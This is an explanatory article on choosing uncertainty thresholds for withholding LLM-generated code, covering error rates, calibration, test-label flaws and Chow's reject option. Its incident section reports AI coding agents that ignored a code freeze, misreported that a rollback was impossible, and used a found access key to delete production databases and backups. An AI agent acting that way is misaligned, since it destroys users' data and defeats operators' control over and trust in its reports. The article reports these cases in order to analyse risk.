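# Setting an uncertainty threshold for abstention when language models write code

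## How a threshold turns an uncertainty score into a decision, and how its errors are counted

An abstention policy accepts or withholds a language model's output according to a score. In code generation, the output is a program, and a higher score means greater uncertainty. The policy withholds programs that score above a threshold. Whoever runs the system chooses the threshold, which determines how many wrong programs reach the user and how many correct ones are withheld.

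Developers want such a rule because a generated program may not work, and often there is no complete test suite or reference solution to check it against. Failure rates vary widely between models. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, measured pass@1, the share of tasks on which the first program generated passes every test. On LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 competitive-programming problems, pass@1 ranged from 30.83% for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 82.73% for Claude Opus 4.5. The coding agents of late 2026 rarely fail on an isolated request, but their mistakes still accumulate when each request builds on the code left by the previous one. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found that ten agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time but only 51% of chains of 20 requests.

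### From prompt to decision

Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, work through an example in which two models are asked for a function that counts the passengers over sixty in a list of booking strings, where two particular characters of each string hold the age. The system sends each model the prompt several times and groups the resulting programs into clusters that it judges to behave identically. It then computes an uncertainty score from how widely the programs spread over the clusters. Three programs from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct all read the right characters and fell into one cluster, for a score of 0. Three from codegen-6B-mono, an older open model, each read a different wrong part of the string, for a score of about 7.4. With a threshold of 2, for example, the system would return the first model's program and withhold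 the second's.

Written out, with U for the uncertainty score and τ for the threshold, the rule is:

- accept the program if U ≤ τ
- withhold it if U > τ

He and colleagues use exactly this form, as does *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026). Sharma and David contradict themselves on the direction. In one passage, the model abstains when the entropy exceeds the threshold, but in a later one, scores above the threshold count as good. Only the first rule makes sense for an uncertainty score, since the second would suit a confidence score, where a high value means the model is sure.

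The rule uses only the uncertainty score, not whether the program is correct, so every error comes from the score putting a program on the wrong side of τ. Raising τ can only add accepted programs, but it adds both correct and wrong ones, and lowering it removes both.

Some systems score the task instead of the individual program. In *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) want the model to decline a task that it would probably fail even with several attempts. They measure the probability that k randomly drawn programs are all wrong. If 2 of 10 sampled programs are correct, the probability that three drawn at random from the ten are all wrong is 56/120, or 47%, and the model should decline if the operator's limit is lower than that. Declining can therefore be right even when one of the sampled programs works.

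When a system withholds a program, the request remains unresolved, and the harm from a mistaken refusal depends largely on what happens next. The system can pass the request to a person. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, studied such hand-offs with agents stuck on faults in their environment, such as a source folder they had no permission to change. These agents had a different reason to stop than uncertainty about a program, but the person taking over needs a usable report in both cases. On faults that only outside help could clear, giving agents a tool for filing a ticket cut the share of runs that used up their step budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. A language model acting as judge rated 74.1% of the tickets sufficient for the recipient to act on. Nearly all the others lacked an adequate account of what the agent had already done and checked.

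The system can also try again. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed and allowed one repair, which raised chain completion from 51% to 59%. Their signal came from hidden tests, so it was always right, unlike any uncertainty score. They also simulated false alarms by randomly rejecting correct submissions from two agents, and about 98% of the needless repair rounds left the work passing. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points, while rejecting half of them erased most of the gain. Wrongly withholding a program therefore does fairly little harm when an automatic retry follows, and presumably more when an engineer has to read the program. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) studies uncertainty scores themselves as the trigger for self-correction, and reports that scores from a single pass through the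 model correlate only weakly with correctness.

Neither of these helps much when the request is ambiguous, because more sampling cannot reveal what the developer meant, but a clarifying question can.

### An external threshold and a model's own refusal

Much of the research on abstention concerns models that themselves reply "I don't know". *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and traces it to three sources: the query may be unanswerable, the model may lack the knowledge, or an answer may conflict with human values. An uncertainty threshold for code addresses mainly the lack of knowledge. Because the threshold sits outside the model, an operator can move it and get a different trade-off from the same scores without retraining the model or writing a new prompt.

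A model's own refusal depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models true-or-false logic questions that all had an answer, then added "Unknown" as an extra option. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. When the researchers removed the option and repeated the questions the models had declined, the models got about 66% of them right. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. Accuracy over all the questions was about 79% without the option, so the models were declining harder questions than average, but they also declined many that they would have answered correctly. On multiple-choice questions the extra option made little difference.

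A refusal also doesn't show what caused it. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) computed a direction in the internal activations of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for each of the survey's three sources of abstention. Adding such a direction in the middle layers made the model refuse questions it could answer, and a direction computed for one source also changed refusals that stemmed from the others. Training also changes how often a model abstains. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that, among models from 2024 and 2025, fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by an average of 24% on questions where the model should abstain. With an external threshold, a new model version also changes the scores, but the operator can measure the resulting harm on labelled tasks and set a new threshold.

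A threshold may not catch requests that rest on a mistaken assumption. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested how well a model's confidence in its answer identifies questions that should not be answered. Confidence was close to useless on real users' questions that rested on a false premise, which the five models answered as fluently as sound questions. The experiments did not involve code, but the same could happen with a coding request. All ten sampled programs may implement the mistaken assumption identically, and the uncertainty score will then be low.

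### The four outcomes

Evaluating a policy requires running it on programs already known to be correct or wrong. The policy either accepts or withholds each one. For example, a model might write one program for each of 1,000 tasks, with 300 of the programs correct, and the policy might accept 200 of the correct programs and 35 of the 700 wrong ones.

| | Policy accepts | Policy withholds | Total |
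|---|---|---|---|
| Program is correct | 200 (true positives) | 100 (false negatives) | 300 |
| Program is wrong | 35 (false positives) | 665 (true negatives) | 700 |
| Total | 235 | 765 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a wrong program that the policy accepts, and a false negative is a correct program that it withholds. The rates differ only in which cells are in the numerator and denominator. The two right-hand columns give each rate for a policy that withholds everything and for one that accepts everything.

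| Rate | Calculation | This policy | Withhold all | Accept all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | correct programs ÷ all programs | 300/1,000 = 30% | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | accepted wrong ÷ all wrong | 35/700 = 5% | 0% | 100% |
| False negative rate | withheld correct ÷ all correct | 100/300 = 33.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Error rate among accepted programs | accepted wrong ÷ all accepted | 35/235 = 14.9% | undefined | 70% |
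| Coverage | accepted ÷ all tasks | 235/1,000 = 23.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Accuracy | (accepted correct + withheld wrong) ÷ all | 865/1,000 = 86.5% | 70% | 30% |

Accuracy here measures how often the policy's decisions are right, not how often the code is. A system that never hands over a program scores 70%, because 70% of the programs are wrong, so the policy's 86.5% is a gain of 16.5 points over withholding everything. The survey by Wen and colleagues lists a measure called effective reliability, which is correct answers given minus wrong answers given, divided by all questions. For this policy it is (200 − 35)/1,000, also 16.5%. The two figures match because the 665 wrong programs that the policy withholds count equally for it and for the policy that withholds everything, so they cancel when one accuracy is subtracted from the other. Both measures give equal and opposite weight to accepting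 a wrong program and accepting a correct one. With other weights, a different threshold may be best.

All of these rates except the base rate depend on the threshold. To evaluate a score before choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen wrong program as more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. A high AUROC indicates that good thresholds may exist but does not identify one.

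### Why a low false positive rate is not enough

The policy in the table has an FPR of 5%, but about one in seven of the programs it lets through is wrong. A developer who receives a program cares about the second figure. The FPR is the share of wrong programs that get through, and it doesn't depend on how many correct programs also get through.

A policy can have a low FPR even when most of the programs it accepts are wrong. If a policy ignores the score and accepts each program with a probability of 5%, it accepts on average 35 of the 700 wrong programs and 15 of the 300 correct ones. Its FPR is 5%, the same as before, but 70% of the programs it accepts are wrong, the same share as if it accepted every program.

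The base rate matters just as much. Write b for the base rate and TPR for the true positive rate, the share of correct programs that the policy accepts (200/300, or 66.7%, in the example). Then:

error rate among accepted = FPR × (1 − b) / [FPR × (1 − b) + TPR × b]

With b at 30%, this gives the 14.9% in the table. If b drops to 10%, as on much harder tasks, and the FPR and TPR stay the same, the error rate among accepted programs rises to 40%.

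Base rates vary this much in practice, even for one model. In experiments by Cuadron and Gupta, Claude Opus 4.8 completed about 95% of requests when it started from the human developers' code, but 66% when the requests came in chains and it had to build on its own earlier work. With the same FPR and TPR, the formula gives an error rate among accepted programs of 0.4% in the first case and 3.7% in the second, roughly nine times as high. The real change could be larger or smaller, since a harder setting probably shifts the FPR and TPR as well.

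Reporting both the FPR and the TPR at least shows when a policy does no better than the lottery, for which the two rates are equal. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review finished implementations and accept or reject them, so each reviewer acted as a kind of abstention policy. Seven accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations, an FPR too high for deployment. The other three were stricter but rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. The TPR minus the FPR was at most 0.15 for all ten, compared with 0.62 for the policy in the table.

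### What counts as "positive"

In the table, a positive is a program the policy accepts. Many papers use the word for the opposite, so their numbers mean something different. A single paper may also use both meanings. He et al. define the FPR as the fraction of incorrect solutions that the policy accepts, but their AUROC is for predicting failure, so there a positive is a wrong program.

Zhou and colleagues treat "should abstain" as the positive class and report precision (the share of refusals that were right) and the F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of tasks calling for refusal that the system refused). They avoid recall as a main measure because a system that refuses most tasks scores well on it. If every wrong program among the 1,000 counts as one to refuse, precision is 665/765, or 86.9%, and recall is 665/700, or 95%. Withholding every program would raise recall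 to 100% and still give an F1 score of 82%, not far below the policy's 91%. When most programs are wrong, the F1 score therefore only partly penalizes excessive refusal.

Papers also use the same name for different measures. Itai and colleagues define the abstention rate as the share of queries requiring abstention on which the model abstains, while Wen and colleagues define it as the share of all queries on which the model abstains. On the 1,000 programs, the same policy has an abstention rate of 95% by the first definition and 76.5% by the second.

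The error rate among accepted programs has several names. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, call it selective risk. *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (2025) limits the same quantity under the name false discovery rate, and refers to coverage as selection efficiency. Another measure divides the number of accepted wrong programs by the number of all programs, which gives 3.5% in the example. Sharma and David appear to use this measure, since the accuracy, false positives and false negatives they report for each method add up to about 100%. "A false positive figure of 5%" could therefore describe three quite different policies, so it is safest to check the denominator.

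The error counts also depend on how "correct" is defined. He et al. require a program to pass every test, whereas Sharma and David accept one that passes 90% of them. The looser definition turns some false positives into true positives even though the code is the same.

### Calibration data and test data

To choose a threshold, a developer needs calibration data, which are labelled tasks, usually with test suites, that show whether each generated program was correct and what score it received. The developer tries many values of τ on these data and keeps the one that best meets a chosen standard, such as the highest accuracy or an FPR below some limit.

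Error rates will look too low if they are measured on the same data used to choose the threshold. Among a hundred candidate thresholds, some will do well partly because a few wrong programs in this sample happened to score just above them, and choosing the best performer favours these lucky candidates. An unbiased estimate needs test data, which are labelled tasks that played no part in the choice. All programs for a given task should go on the same side of the split, because they share the task's difficulty and tend to share its pitfalls. If a task had ten programs, putting five on each side would leak information across the split.

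Labelled tasks are scarce, and cross-validation uses each one both to choose the threshold and to test it. In the five-fold version, the researcher divides the tasks into five parts, chooses the threshold on four, and counts the errors on the fifth. The researcher repeats this until every part has served once as test data, then averages the results. This is how He and colleagues chose and tested their thresholds. The average describes the procedure for choosing a threshold, not any single threshold, since the five rounds may produce five different values of τ. Each round also has so few wrong programs that a single one can noticeably change the result. A fifth of LiveCodeBench is 211 tasks, and GPT-4o-mini, with a pass@1 of 49.24%, gets about 107 of them wrong, so accepting one more wrong program raises that round's FPR by almost one percentage point.

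More elaborate systems need to divide the tasks into more than two parts. Wagner uses four: one to train the score, one to tune the threshold, one to certify that the threshold's error rate stays within a limit, and one for the final test. A score trained on the calibration tasks will separate right answers from wrong ones better on those tasks than on new ones.

Researchers sometimes also rebalance their data. Sharma and David discarded some of the wrong programs at random, because so many were wrong that rejecting everything would have looked like a good policy. For any fixed threshold, discarding programs this way leaves the FPR and the false negative rate unchanged on average, since each is calculated from only wrong programs or only correct ones. Accuracy, coverage and the error rate among accepted programs change, and the threshold that maximises accuracy may change too.

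Even with a clean split, the results apply only to tasks like those in it. Zhou and colleagues' method assumes that future tasks come independently from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, though they report that rules calibrated on one dataset worked well on others in their experiments. Salem and colleagues set a threshold to keep the error rate on multiple-choice questions within a limit, but when they moderately changed the mix of question groups at test time, the policy exceeded that limit in up to 47% of trials.

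## Incident reports and test audits: what wrong code costs when it is run, and how it passes checks

Withholding a correct program usually means another attempt or some extra work for an engineer. Accepting a wrong one may do no more harm than that if somebody reads it before it runs, but if a machine runs it at once, a company can lose its database. It is also hard to know how often a policy accepts wrong programs, because developers mostly judge correctness by running tests, which some wrong programs pass and some correct ones fail.

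### Deleted databases

In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a production database, which holds an application's live records. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who was building an application on Replit, a platform where agents write and run code. He had called a code freeze, during which nothing should change, and had told the agent to show him every proposed change first. In screenshots that SFist (2025) describes, the agent wrote that it had disregarded this instruction. It also told him that a rollback would not work, but according to Fortune (2025) he recovered the data by hand. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company then began automatically separating development databases from production ones, and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. Until then the freeze had apparently depended on the agent's compliance,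 since the agent still had access to delete the data.

*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor wiped the database of a startup called PocketOS in nine seconds. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) adds that the agent was on a routine task when it found an access key in the company's code. It used the key to reach the production database, then deleted both the database and its backups. A key with narrower rights, or backups that the key could not reach, would have limited the loss.

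Three months later, Claude Opus 5 treated a production environment as a test environment and destroyed another developer's database. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that backups restored only part of the data, and blames the agent's unrestricted permissions.

The Replit case is the best documented of these because the company confirmed it. Journalists don't count the commands that ran harmlessly, so these stories show how large a loss can be but not how likely one is.

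It is also unclear whether an uncertainty threshold would have stopped any of these deletions. A command that deletes a database can be correct code, and the error was in where it ran. Ten sampled commands might all have been identical, which would give an uncertainty score of zero. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes what looks more like an ordinary bug. Junctions are folders that link to other folders. A deletion routine that follows them empties folders nobody asked it to touch, and it would pass any test that ran on folders without links. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* names the agent as Claude Code and gives the time as 103 seconds, but treats the story as an allegation.

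### Code that a person reviews or a sandbox contains

A wrong program does much less harm in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it cannot reach anything valuable. *BaxBench* (2025) is a benchmark of 392 tasks in which models write the server side of web applications. The researchers run each program in its own container and then attack it. A vulnerable program there uses some computing time and lowers the model's score. The protection depends on what else is in the sandbox, though. An agent that finds a working key and has network access, as at PocketOS, can do damage well outside it.

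Human review also stops many bad programs before they run, but it takes time and rejects some good code. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) without telling them who had written each one. Even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among the reviewers, roughly half of the patches that passed the automated tests would not have been merged. That inconsistency was considerable, as the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before and accepted only 68% of them.

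An abstention policy can therefore use a higher uncertainty threshold when the code goes to a review queue than when it goes to a machine with production access. Decision theory gives a way to calculate the threshold from the two losses.

### How a small error rate accumulates

Write e for the error rate among accepted programs and n for the number of programs accepted. If errors are independent, the probability that at least one accepted program is wrong is:

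P(at least one wrong) = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 1% and 100 acceptances, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

| Error rate among accepted programs | 10 accepted | 100 accepted | 1,000 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

To keep the probability of at least one error below 5% over 100 acceptances, an operator needs an error rate of about 0.05%, or one wrong program in roughly 1,950. The FPR cannot be used as e in this formula. The example policy with an FPR of 5% had an error rate of 14.9% among accepted programs, and at that rate five acceptances are enough to make at least one error more likely than not (55%).

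Real errors are rarely independent, because programs for the same project share its pitfalls. Suppose the 100 programs come in ten groups of ten, and each group is either all correct or all wrong. The chance of any error then falls from 63% to 9.6%, but errors come ten at a time. The expected number of wrong programs is n × e, here one, whether or not the errors are independent.

Most wrong programs don't delete a database. If, for illustration, 1% of accepted programs are wrong and one in 100 of those does serious damage when it runs, the chance of serious damage reaches 63% only after 10,000 acceptances. An agent that runs its own commands all day can reach that number fairly soon. We can't estimate the real rate of serious damage from press reports, because they leave out the wrong programs that did no harm.

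### Flaws that functional tests miss

Security flaws are the clearest example of wrong code that works. In an example from *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a function that imports documents can handle every ordinary archive correctly and still let a specially crafted one write files outside its folder. The benchmark has 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. Its specifications describe what the software should do without mentioning security. Hidden functional tests check the described behaviour, and hidden security tests replay an attack against the running program.

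Six agents passed the functional tests on between 73.6% and 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of passing both the functional and the security tests, at only 25.1%, so at least 65% of each agent's working programs were insecure. The tasks all come from places where a human developer had already left a vulnerability, and the researchers favoured the harder ones, so the share in everyday code is presumably much lower. An earlier benchmark, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), found that on similar tasks, 79.3% of the working solutions from its most successful agent, which ran on Claude 4 Sonnet, were insecure.

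Newer models write working, secure code more often, though sources disagree. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, tested 380,800 programs from 32 models with attack inputs. In all seven model families, the newest release wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest, but some of every family's working code was still insecure. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), by a company that sells security testing, reports an average pass rate of 56% over four years, with no change. The academic study is better evidence about the trend because it follows the same families across three releases on the same tasks.

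The rate also depends on the surrounding code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), every agent wrote secure C and C++ code less often when the existing code was insecure. A threshold calibrated on a secure codebase may therefore let through more insecure programs when used on an insecure one.

Uncertainty scores are especially poor at detecting such flaws, because sampled programs that share a vulnerability behave identically on ordinary inputs and so get a low score. Labels that come from functional tests alone also miss these flaws, so a policy that accepts all these programs appears to have no false positives.

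Another danger is that models sometimes invent package names. A package is reusable code that developers install by name from a public registry, so an attacker can register malicious code under an invented name and wait for someone to install it. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 answers to programming questions from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names in these answers, about the same as commercial models in 2024. All five models invented 104 names in common, and 54 of these are one character away from the name of a real package, so a reviewer could easily miss them.

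Small models invent package names far more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that 24.7% of Python package names were invented across eight models, some with under two billion parameters. Adding retrieved, relevant information to the prompt reduced this to 11.5%.

Checking the registry before installing a package catches an invented name that nobody has registered, but not one that an attacker has registered. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, and that at least one of the 25 contained malware. Defenders and researchers also reserve names, so not all 25 registrations are attacks. At least 23 other names suggested by the models had once belonged to malware that the registries had since removed.

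Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported invention rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. These were too high, partly because the check counted correct import statements as inventions when a package's import name differed from its registered name. Correcting this and some smaller errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Test suites also reject some correct code, and they accept some wrong code.

### Tests that pass wrong code

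*AutoCode* (2025) measures how often tests that a language model generates for programming contests pass wrong programs and fail correct ones. Its best test suites passed 1.3% of the programs that the official judges had rejected, and failed 1.2% of those that the judges had accepted. Contest problems have precise specifications and official judges with large test sets, and most benchmarks have had neither.

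The problem of weak tests became widely known in 2023, when the EvalPlus project wrote about 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a popular set of short Python problems, and showed that the original tests had passed wrong programs. *OJBench* (2025) reports the same pattern for contest problems, where every model's score fell as the number of tests grew.

Later audits have concentrated on SWE-bench, in which a model must resolve real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. The tests for each task come from the change the developers made to resolve the issue. They were written to check that one change, so they may miss mistakes the developers did not make. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers screened for quality.

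SWE-bench checks a patch by running only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all the other test files too, on passing patches from three tools, and on average 7.8% of the patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to expose differences between each patch and the developers' own, and found differences in 29.6% of the patches. Because a difference is not necessarily an error, they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not settle the other 51. From this they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which is probably low because it counts none of the unsettled ones.

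Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote wrong patches on purpose and, whenever one passed the existing tests, added a test to catch it. In one task, a database password has to be converted to text before the program passes it on, but the original test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion had passed. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

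Stronger tests can also contain errors. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found that in 53 of them the new tests required details specific to the developers' solution. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8% figure. Excluding the 53 tasks still leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%, so over-strict tests don't explain the result.

METR's figure of about half is even higher because maintainers rejected patches for poor style as well as for failing to fix the problem. A false positive rate for correctness should not include patches rejected only for style.

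### Tests that reject right code

*SWE-ABS* and the study by Wang and colleagues mainly address scores that are too high. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) instead examines 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the description did not mention. For example, one test imported a function named `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

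Those percentages apply only to tasks that o3 often failed, where faulty tests are bound to be common. The 82 tasks with faulty tests make up 16% of the whole benchmark, and there may be more among the tasks that OpenAI did not audit. METR found far fewer. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches rejected on only one issue, though this is a small sample.

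OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of SWE-bench Verified's solutions or task descriptions from memory. It stopped reporting scores on that benchmark and recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro. Memorised tasks are misleading for setting a threshold even when their tests are sound. A model that has memorised a solution will probably write it the same way every time, so the uncertainty score will separate correct code from incorrect code better than it would on new tasks.

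OpenAI soon withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken too. The audit found both over-strict tests and tests that an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers found the second kind in 9.4% of all tasks, while a review by AI agents under human supervision found it in 4.1%. These figures differ by more than a factor of two, so even the error rate of a test suite is only roughly known.

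### What wrong labels do to a measured false positive rate

Suppose a policy accepts 1,000 programs and all of them pass their tests, so the reported error rate is zero. If 5% of test-passing programs are wrong, and the accepted ones are typical, 50 of the 1,000 are wrong. At the 19.8% rate that Yu and colleagues found, 198 would be wrong.

The effect on the FPR depends on how many programs fail the tests. If another 1,000 programs fail and the policy withholds them all, the true FPR is 50/1,050, or 4.8%. If a better model produces only 50 failing programs, the reported FPR is still zero, but the true FPR is 50/100, or 50%. As models improve, fewer of their programs fail the tests, so the tests miss a larger share of their mistakes.

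The earlier example policy accepted 200 of 300 correct programs and 35 of 700 wrong ones. Suppose the "correct" and "wrong" labels came from tests, and we change the labels in one direction at a time.

| | As reported | 5% of passing programs are wrong | 5% of failing programs are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs | 700 | 715 | 665 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 35 | 45 | about 12 |
| FPR | 5.0% | 6.3% | 1.8% |
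| Error rate among accepted programs | 14.9% | 19.1% | about 5% |

Both corrections assume that the policy accepts two thirds of the mislabelled programs, the same share as for passing programs in general. If 5% of the passing programs are wrong, there are 15 more errors, 10 of which the policy accepted. If 5% of the failing programs are correct, 35 programs are relabelled as correct, about 23 of which the policy accepted. In that case, nearly two thirds of its reported false positives were correct code.

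Errors in test-based labels bias any threshold chosen from them. When tests pass wrong code, mistakes with low uncertainty scores are counted as successes, so the developer sets the threshold too high and lets more mistakes through. Tests that reject correct code lead the developer to set it too low, and the policy then withholds programs that work.

The assumption about two thirds matters as well. A good score might rank hidden errors as more uncertain than truly correct programs, so the policy would accept fewer of them. But a model probably makes many of the hidden errors consistently. Of 100 patches that only Yu and colleagues' stronger tests rejected, 47 contained logic errors and 35 fixed the main case but missed others. If a model overlooks the same case in every sample, the policy may accept hidden errors as readily as correct code.

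Better labels are the remedy, and some take little work to get. Running a project's complete test suite, as Wang and colleagues did, requires no new tests, and fuzzing can add tests by generating inputs automatically. People can also read a random sample of the accepted programs. If 5% of them are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one wrong program, although the reader still has to recognise it.

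## Decision theory: which cut-off is best for given costs

If a system can estimate how likely a program is to be correct, the best cut-off depends only on how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. Let p be the probability that the program is correct, a the cost of accepting a wrong program, and b the cost of withholding a correct one. Both costs come on top of whatever the right decision would have cost. Accepting does harm only if the program is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × a. Withholding does harm only if the program is correct, so its expected cost is p × b. The system should therefore accept when:

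(1 − p) × a ≤ p × b, which is the same as p ≥ a/(a + b)

| Cost of accepting a wrong program | Accept if p is at least |
|---|---|
| a = b | 0.5 |
| a = 3b | 0.75 |
| a = 9b | 0.9 |
| a = 99b | 0.99 |

Maximising accuracy assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same, because it counts each mistake once. If releasing a wrong program costs 99 times as much as withholding a working one (a = 99b), an operator would withhold up to 99 working programs to keep out one wrong one.

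The costs also determine whether a policy is better than withholding every program. The example policy that accepted 35 of 700 wrong programs and withheld 100 of 300 correct ones has a total cost of 35a + 100b. With equal costs this is 135b, less than half the 300b cost of withholding everything. If a is 9b, the total is 415b, and withholding everything has the lower cost. The two options have equal costs when a is about 5.7b.

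The cost of a wrong program, a, is hard to estimate because most wrong programs do little damage but a few can destroy a database. Most operators don't know even roughly how often this happens, and the best cut-off depends on it. Suppose that withholding a correct program wastes half an hour of an engineer's time, that a wrong program takes two hours to find and repair, and that some wrong programs also destroy data worth 500 hours of work. If one wrong program in 1,000 destroys data, a is 2.5 hours and the cut-off is 0.83. If one in 100 does, the cut-off is 0.93, and if one in ten does, it is 0.99.

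### Chow's reject option

C. K. Chow worked out a rule of this kind in 1957 for machines that read printed characters on documents such as cheques, and developed the theory further in 1970. The machine could either identify a character or reject it for a rescan or manual inspection. Each outcome had its own cost, and a misread character usually cost much more than a rejected one because the error went undetected.

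In the 1970 version, the machine accepts its best guess if the probability that it is right is at least 1 − r, where r is the cost of a rejection as a fraction of the cost of an error. Both costs are measured relative to accepting a correct guess. Unlike b, Chow's cost of rejection is the same whether the guess was right or wrong. This often fits code better, since an engineer has to read a withheld program either way. If reading it takes half an hour and accepting a wrong program loses five hours, r is 0.1 and the cut-off is 0.9. The first formula gives the same cut-off if a is 4.5 hours rather than five, because the engineer would have spent half an hour on the wrong program even if it had been withheld.

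Chow also proved that the error rate among accepted items cannot exceed r, because each accepted item has at most a probability r of being wrong. The error rate is usually well below r. The first rejections prevent the most errors per item rejected, because they remove the items most likely to be wrong. At the cut-off, r is the share of rejected items that would have been errors, so with r at 0.01, an operator who withholds another 100 programs prevents about one error.

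Chow also showed that, if the probabilities are right, the operator can calculate the error rate from the share of items rejected at each threshold, without any labels. This would be useful for code, where labels come from imperfect tests. In practice, however, the probabilities are estimates. Fukunaga and Kessell tried the method in 1972 on normal distributions whose parameters they had estimated from data, and found that it underestimated the actual error.

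### The trade-off between risk and coverage

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, separated the question of what a system can achieve from the question of what its errors cost. For each level of coverage, there is a lowest achievable risk, which for code is the error rate among accepted programs. Plotting one against the other gives the risk–coverage curve. A set of costs then picks out one point on it. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs d, the average cost per task is:

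d × (1 − coverage) + risk × coverage

The example policy has a coverage of 23.5% and a risk of 14.9%. When d is 0.1, its cost is 0.11 per task, slightly more than the 0.10 for withholding everything.

Critics of this approach point out that many users cannot assign a cost to a rejection. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe two alternatives, both from earlier work by Pietraszek. The user can limit the risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise the risk. A minimum coverage suits a team with limited time for review. If a system writes 1,000 programs a day and engineers can review 200, the system can abstain on at most 200, so coverage must be at least 80%, which determines the threshold. Limiting the risk suits a team that has promised its users a certain quality. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) reports that the optimal strategy was already known for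 Chow's cost model, but only in special cases for a limit on risk.

El-Yaniv and Wiener's theorems cover the case in which the system must make no errors. They assume that the data contain no noise and that one of the rules the learner can choose from is always right. Even then, for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary, they construct data on which a learner can be certain of zero errors only by rejecting everything. On more benign data, such as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, the learner can meet the same guarantee and still accept a useful share of cases. Requiring zero false positives may therefore leave very little to accept, depending on the data.

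### Confidence targets in evaluations

Most benchmarks treat a refusal as a failure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) examined ten popular evaluations and found that nine, including SWE-bench, marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". A wrong patch therefore scores the same as no patch. In the cost formula this means a = 0, so the cut-off is 0 and the model should always guess.

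They propose that the instructions for each question state a confidence target, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

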